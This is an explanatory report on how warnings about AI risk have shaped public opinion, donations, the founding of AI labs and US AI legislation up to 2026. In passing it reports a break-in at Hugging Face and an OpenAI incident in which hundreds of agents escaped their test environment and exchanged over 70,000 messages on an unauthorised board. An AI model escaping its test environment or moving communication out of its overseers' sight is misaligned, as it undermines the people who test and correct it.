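Most of these studies predate the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, one before news of the break-in and one after. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like fearmongering in July, but now both conservatives and liberals found it plausible.

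The most effective script started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described Hugging Face, moved on to possible catastrophes and ended with specific rules. This suggests that campaigners can raise both everyday harms and extinction, because people may be more willing to listen to warnings about extinction if they have just heard about everyday harms.

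The comparison between the rounds is far from a controlled experiment because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but still seemed to take the risk seriously. That is mild evidence against Amodei's view that such language puts listeners off. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

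The messenger may matter less when the subject is more familiar. The economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors ran an online experiment on AI's energy use. Negative messages increased support for regulation, and whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made very little difference.

### Most people already support rules

Engagious found in July that participants supported its six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Conservatives preferred these proposals to the general idea of "more regulation". Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support a safety law.

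Telling people about AI laws may not make them want regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 23% had heard of the European Union's planned rules. In the paper's statistical model, awareness of the rules accounted for 0.3% of the variation in support for regulation, while views on whether the rules were strict enough accounted for 32.9%.

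Fear seemed to influence views on regulation. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Of those who thought the rules too weak, 93% supported legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought them too strict. A warning might therefore increase support by making current rules look inadequate. But the survey took place only once and in one country, so it can't show whether fear came first, and support was already so high that it had little room to rise.

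In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed each of 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose between the two in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over companies or for international over national rules.

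The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in the kind of regulation they preferred. The link with personal effects fits the self-reference explanation, but because the researchers randomised the proposals and not the respondents' fears, the results do not show that a frightening message would change anyone's choice. In China the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. An American campaigner for a worldwide treaty would have more persuading to do than one for domestic safety tests.

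### From belief to action

A message that changes beliefs may be the wrong one for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. Some outcomes were real actions, such as signing petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on people's actions, but these did not correlate with their effects on attitudes. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour did so more effectively than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes.

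Those experiments studied persuasion by chatbots, not AI risk, so the result may not carry over to a leaflet or a speech. Still, it is a serious reason not to choose a campaign message by how much it raises people's estimate of the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI among their outcomes, but the main text of their article gives results only for beliefs.

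None of these researchers showed similar groups different messages, about extinction, jobs or both, and then reported how many people in each group contacted a legislator, gave money or changed their vote. None checked weeks later whether a change of mind had lasted. The effect on journalists and legislators is also unmeasured, although ControlAI's briefings depend on it.

A basic test would be affordable. Suppose 2% of people sign a petition after reading about extinction and 3% after reading about jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

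(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 people.

Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. Recruiting 7,600 people at that price would cost about $63,000, a tenth of what PauseAI says it has spent since 2023.

Campaigners could also test messages on people who have not signed up for a study. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the pictures and wording of advertisements for local climate events, comparing urgent appeals with polite invitations. An AI campaign could advertise a meeting with a warning about extinction in some neighbourhoods and one about children in others, then count how many people come from each.

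## Where the money went

It is hard to tell whether a leaflet leads anyone to give money. The influences on a few very rich donors are easier to trace, because they or the people they funded have described what the donor read or heard, how much money the donor provided and what it was for. Some of these donors funded research on making AI safe, others backed companies that build AI, and several did both.

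A donor who gives after a speech might have given anyway, or the recipient might have found the same money elsewhere.

### Peter Thiel, the Singularity Summits and DeepMind

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, held a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute until 2009, with starting the summits and recruiting Peter Thiel as a donor. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook.

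*Thiel Foundation*, a page on the longevity website Live Forever Club, lists some of the gifts. Thiel offered $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and another $200,000 the following year. He also joined the institute's advisory board and took part in the first summit in May 2006. The page gives a total of over $1.6 million. It is a weak source for exact sums, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000. The first of these gifts came three months before the first summit, so something other than the summit must have persuaded Thiel to start giving.

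According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), Thiel said at the 2007 summit that the only real choice for investors was to bet that the singularity would succeed wildly, not that humanity was doomed. An investor who bet correctly on doom would not survive to profit from it. Even investors who take the danger seriously therefore have a financial reason to back the people building superintelligence.

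In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind, which aimed to build general-purpose AI. According to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), it had no product or revenue, and almost every investor refused. According to *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025) also describes Yudkowsky as a link between the company and Thiel.

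Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and opened with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Thiel invested about $2.25 million. That single investment in building AI was more than the total the Live Forever Club records him giving the institute.

Without the summit, DeepMind would probably have started later or with less money, since few investors were interested at the time. Interest soon grew. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, says Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014.

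Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now funds AI safety, invested in DeepMind through his fund, which joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He gave these details in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting the common claim that he was another of DeepMind's first backers.

### Bostrom's book and Elon Musk's $10 million

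Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, which published its open letter on robust and beneficial AI the same month. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The Cambridge centre CSER, which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015).

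GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the institute spent the first part of the money. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. Musk's gift supplied $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The average grant was about $194,000. The winners included MIRI and projects on learning what people want by watching their behaviour, on AI systems that explain their decisions and on keeping weapons under human control.

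Musk's gift funded what Open Philanthropy called the first grant programme aimed explicitly at mainstream academic research on AI safety. The link between talk and money is unusually clear here, since Bostrom's book, the conference and the gift came within about six months. But Musk was worried before the book appeared. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to keep an eye on a technology he thought could be dangerous. Bostrom and the conference probably did more to give him a place to send the money than to create his fear.

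Open Philanthropy thought that without its grant, this programme would almost certainly have rejected the extra projects. It thought some would probably have found money elsewhere, but that it was far from clear that most would. It also worried that attention to the field might bring counterproductive regulation, though it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance.

The grant also shows how few people the elite route can involve. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the applications. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed these ties, but an outsider with a different view of AI risk would have had fewer ways to reach the donors.

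### OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In a May email to Musk, which became public years later when Musk sued OpenAI, he wrote that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be better if somebody other than Google developed it first. Google already owned DeepMind, and Hagey reports that Altman's conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress also contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

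Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, some of them from Thiel. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly one-seventh of the announced sum.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. But the money supported a laboratory that was also making AI more capable. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion, after which donations hardly mattered to OpenAI's growth.

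OpenAI's founding is the best-documented case of warnings about AI leading people to fund more capable AI. Altman wrote down the reasoning at the time, and it started from the danger of superintelligence. He and Musk might have started an AI laboratory anyway, since both were rich and interested in technology. But they seem much less likely to have founded a non-profit to keep Google from controlling superintelligence if people had not been debating the subject.

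### Open Philanthropy and the safety field

At first, Karnofsky did not think AI risk deserved money. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and the following year Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about its importance. Because he had publicly rejected the argument, his change of mind is better evidence of persuasion than a donation from someone who agreed from the start.

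Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their philanthropic organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, became MIRI's largest donor, giving $15.9 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was a bit sceptical of the cause when he arrived. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original case rested on a low probability of a very large outcome.

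Berger also said that organisations like Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, which supports his claim, though he has an interest in making it. Redwood then helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, so an argument that donors accepted a decade earlier led them to fund expertise that people needed in 2026.

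Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

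Coefficient's stated reasons for this growth are faster progress in AI, the AI companies' revenue, its staff's own use of AI and the prospect of new donors. It doesn't list recent public warnings. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of the main funders, reports that nearly all the big ones have been in the field for a long time. AI's fame in the past few years has not yet brought in much safety money from new funders. The early talk of superintelligence, which reached a few donors before 2016, may therefore have raised more for safety than all the letters and bestsellers since.

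People newly worried about AI risk might not help much immediately, because somebody has to find good projects to fund. Coefficient says the main limit on its work is staff time, and one of its recruitment posts is titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

### Vitalik Buterin's coins

The largest single gift, which the Future of Life Institute recorded at $665.8 million, owed a lot to luck. In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent about half of all their coins to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as a publicity stunt. The price soared, and Buterin gave some of the coins to the institute.

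MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that Buterin had expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens. It got roughly $500 million. The $665.8 million figure may be the tokens' market value when they arrived, and the $500 million what buyers later paid. Buterin's gift was more than 100 times as large as that of Musk's foundation, the largest donor on the list that PC Gamer used for the same year.

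Buterin already cared about AI risk and has also given MIRI $5.4 million, so talk of superintelligence probably explains why he chose the Future of Life Institute. But the gift was so large because of a craze among cryptocurrency traders. By his own estimate, he had meant to give at most a twentieth of what the coins raised. The institute used the money to move into political advocacy. Its letter calling for a pause and its call to prohibit superintelligence both came after the gift, so the money also paid for more public talk about AI risk.

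### How safety spending compares with AI spending

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* also cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019, which covers only donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The figures for 2026 are far larger on both sides:

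| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Donations for AI safety, 2025 | About $550 million | Eleven funders in the bulletin, added together |
| Donations for AI safety, 2026 | About $1.8 billion | What the same funders were expected to give |
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | More than $720 billion | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta |
| Capital spending by five companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | The same four and SpaceX, which includes Musk's xAI |

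The donation totals are rough. The bulletin counts some money twice, when one fund gives to another. Its $350 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is an estimate made by doubling the amount Longview appeared to have directed in the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as model safety. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient's 2025 grants is $400 million, somewhat more than Coefficient's own figure, which covers a different set of grants.

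The companies' figures come from *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The figures cover spending on data centres, chips and other equipment, including some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. They leave out salaries, electricity and all spending by other AI companies.

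On these numbers, the five companies will spend about $460 for every dollar that donors give to safety. The donations exclude company and government spending on safety, including British public money. If that spending added another $2 billion, the ratio would still be almost 220 to 1. Most data centres serve customers rather than train new models, so the ratio also exaggerates how far people making AI more capable outnumber safety researchers.

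Safety funding has been catching up, though from a tiny base. Chang reports that the four companies' spending nearly tripled in two years, while Coefficient's rose about sixfold. For each dollar that Coefficient committed, the four companies spent roughly $1,400 in 2024 and $700 in 2026. These ratios slightly understate the gap, because some of Coefficient's grants will take two or three years to pay out, while the companies are spending their money now.

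### Safety money that depends on AI companies

Much of the next wave of AI safety funding may come from the industry itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's new charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion a few days later. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

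None of this money is certain to go to AI safety. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and they have not settled on recipients. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities for the world's poor and for animals are preparing to ask for a share. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how the amount that could reach AI safety shrinks as donors decide when to sell, how fast to give and which causes to support.

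A widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe is that new AI fortunes could produce at least $37 billion a year in giving. A twentieth of that would roughly double the 2026 total for AI safety. But Berger says Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect, and OpenAI's early pledges are a reason for caution.

This arrangement gives safety researchers a stake in the success of the companies they study. Stan (2026) states this dependence in the title *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A slowdown that cut AI companies' share prices would also shrink the donations. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. But if the non-profit funds safety research, its budget still depends on the value of Anthropic's shares.

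The share sale also tests whether fear attracts investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and presented Anthropic as a normal company. He thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". By his reading, Anthropic's business plan centered on using AI to improve AI, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the sale. When it asked the public for more, it relied on something close to I. J. Good's promise of an intelligence explosion, but said little about his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

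### Whether the warnings sped up the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, and the record of DeepMind's first investment supports what he said about DeepMind, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

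In 2021 several senior OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round, joined by Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic, another funder in the bulletin. Tallinn's charitable fund supports efforts to put speed limits and off-switches on AI. People who feared superintelligence thus helped to start or finance three leading laboratories, and each new laboratory added competition for the others.

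Safety research has also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of how the systems behaved. They presented it as a way to make systems do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Those who think the technology was coming anyway can point to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on chips made for video games. Google bought their company the next year. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of this depended on warnings about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute already wrote of "rapid industry investment" when it announced its first grants in July 2015 (Kumar, 2015, *New International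 Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

This reply is convincing about whether powerful AI would arrive, but less convincing about when it would arrive and who would build it. Google had its own chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had chosen not to offer it widely. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might have begun a year or two later, with Google further ahead.

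Talk of superintelligence could have raised more money for AI capability than for safety, even if it explains most safety funding and very little capability funding. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of this year's $1.8 billion in safety donations would not exist without decades of such talk, but only 1% of the five companies' $828 billion. Talk would then account for about $1.6 billion of safety spending and $8.3 billion of spending on AI. A campaigner therefore cannot dismiss the charge that it sped up AI development by saying that the industry would have spent nearly all its money regardless.

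However, a dollar may do more good in AI safety, which is a small field, than harm in the much larger AI industry. An extra 1% in funding changes little for the industry, while AI safety would barely exist without its donors. The case for having spoken publicly about superintelligence depends on that difference and on researchers using the money well.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had earlier prompted similar promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. He wrote that they could repair cells and make goods extremely cheaply, but might also copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, a danger he called "gray goo".

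The book made nanotechnology famous. In 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later shared a Nobel Prize, said the book had started his interest in the field. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which raised federal spending on nanotechnology research from about $270 million to $464 million in its first full year. The government has since spent more than $40 billion on it.

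Hardly any of the money went to assemblers. The programme paid for research on new materials, better electronics, chemistry and medicine, much of which scientists were already doing under other names, so it's hard to say how much Drexler contributed to the decision to fund it. New microscopes that could move single atoms and the discovery of carbon nanotubes gave the government good reasons to spend money without him.

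Smalley became Drexler's best-known opponent. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, that there was no room for them, and that they would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that he had proposed no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with molecular machines. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of scaring children. George Whitesides, another leading chemist, was also sceptical. When Congress wrote the programme into law that year, it dropped a proposed study of Drexler's molecular manufacturing and asked instead for one on "molecular self-assembly", a subject chemists found respectable.

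Radical visions of AI and nanotechnology attracted attention, and most of the money then went to more ordinary work. Companies are building data centres mainly to sell AI services, much as the government funded nanotechnology to get stronger materials and faster chips. Each vision raised both hopes and fears, and people seeking money preferred to talk about the hopes. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Smalley worried that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against his field.

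The comparison fails for three reasons. Drexler's opponents kept him away from the money and the laboratories, while Hassabis, Altman and Amodei went on to run AI laboratories. Leading chemists rejected Drexler's assemblers, but Hinton and Bengio joined the people warning about AI. Nobody has built an assembler, whereas AI systems can now do many things that sounded like science fiction when Thiel wrote his first cheque.

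Drexler later turned to AI. He joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford and in 2019 published *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he argued that people could get most of the benefits from many specialised AI services without building a single machine with goals of its own.

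## Whether public concern becomes law in the United States

Unlike a donor, who can act on a warning as soon as he believes it, a legislator needs a majority to pass a law, and usually the signature of a governor or president. The few American AI safety measures that reached this stage owed more to experts, company lobbyists and government officials than to frightened voters.

### An order that lasted less than 15 months

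President Biden signed the first broad federal rules for advanced AI on 30 October 2023. His executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to run its own tests.

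Officials had been consulting experts and company heads all year, and in July seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. A film may have helped too, by influencing the president rather than the wider public. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about.

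Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Republicans had promised to revoke it in their 2024 platform, arguing that it held back innovation. Public concern about AI ending humanity had fallen since 2023, so he risked little by keeping the promise. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

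California came close to passing a much stronger law in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He meant it to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the US House.

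Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He had also said that it might have a chilling effect on the industry. Supporters could cite favourable polls, but few Californians were likely to base their vote for governor on the testing of AI models.

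Newsom then asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around similar ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws apply only to the largest developers.

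| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

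SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, ten times the maximum under the two laws that passed. Those laws also left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement, which would have interfered most with how companies work.

Expert persuasion and bargaining with companies explain these two laws better than public pressure does. A third law, SB 243, had a different origin. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, and Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

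Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover" from children's safety to catastrophic risks, and SB 243 is an early test of it. The result so far is discouraging for them, because the law may protect some teenagers but doesn't require anyone to audit a powerful model before release.

Congress has also acted on a harm that people can understand without knowing how a model works. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2.

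### Attempts to bar state AI laws

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to override them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
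| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers revive the idea and look for another bill to carry it | Congress leaves it out of the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatens some states' broadband money | State laws stay in force unless a court blocks them |
| June 2026 | Two members of the House draft a national framework with a three-year preemption | Not enacted |

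The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws was the most lopsided defeat the AI industry has suffered in Congress, but fear of superintelligence had little to do with it. State attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and so did many Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. People with such different worries can join to stop a bill they all dislike, but passing one is harder because they must agree on what it should do.

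By November, Republicans were again trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A later draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

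AI companies want one set of rules instead of 50, and safety campaigners want federal rules that companies cannot escape. In principle, the two sides could agree to a federal law that preempts state laws and sets such rules. But if Congress preempts the states without setting those rules first, campaigners would lose their best leverage, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the main binding rules they have.

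### Early access and export controls

The strongest action any American official took against a frontier model in 2026 did not require a new law. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require licensing.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

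Export controls restrict the sensitive technology that American companies may provide to foreigners. Congress created these powers mainly for weapons and industrial equipment, and officials can apply them quickly and without a vote. After June, every AI company knew that it could lose weeks of sales if it refused a nominally voluntary request.

Concern about national security is the most likely explanation for these measures. Claude Mythos Preview had already raised alarm about cyberattacks, and export controls are a security tool. Voters had not asked for a model to be withdrawn, and the public did not yet know about the break-in at Hugging Face. But outsiders can't check the government's reasons. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework.

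This speed and secrecy are useful against an urgent danger, but they offer little protection against favouritism. Every company can read a published law to learn what it must do, whereas an official using export controls can treat one company more harshly than another without explaining why. The next president can also stop using these powers.

### Insiders ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

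The signatories wanted the option to "buy time" if AI systems began to improve faster than people could understand or control them, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Many readers probably thought they had, since ABC13 Houston ran a CNN report quoting the request under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who also signed, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so themselves before the government got involved. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only the week before, so the public was hearing about it while OpenAI staff were asking for ways to slow AI development.

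On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for pacing. Altman agreed the same day and, like Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Day reports that Elon Musk responded, "Dario is right." In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an international body to set standards for new models. ABC13 Houston lists Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who backed Hassabis's idea.

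After these endorsements, legislators could no longer excuse inaction with the common claim that safety rules would cripple American companies, because the heads of those companies were now asking for restraint. But a statement like "Dario is right" doesn't specify what a bill should contain. A standards body, outside evaluators and a limit on the rate of progress are three different policies, and a chief executive can support the least demanding one while sounding as if he supports them all.

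Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make companies report incidents that happen during internal training and testing, and to preserve the records (*The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson 2026). He also asked for guaranteed access for independent auditors, who would work with government examiners, and for binding standards for high-risk models that companies use internally.

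His main evidence was an incident at OpenAI in which hundreds of agents worked together to escape their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR and Redwood Research investigated, but OpenAI decided when they could start and what they could look at.

SB 53 fills this gap only partly. Under the California law, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Its lawyers could dispute for a long time whether the behaviour meets that threshold. Carson's first request would remove much of the room for argument and would hardly slow research.

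### Congress in September

By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

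Some House Democrats asked Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress passed none before the election. A speaker can block a bill by never scheduling a vote on it, even if most members would support it. Members can force a vote through a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, so in a House with a Republican majority, some Republicans would have had to defy their own leader weeks before an election.

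Republican leaders had spent much of the previous year trying to stop the states from regulating AI. On 21 September, Trump also made the subject a test of loyalty. He wrote that the people warning that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had warned about climate change, and he called the alarm a "Hoax". He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could rein things in if necessary, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

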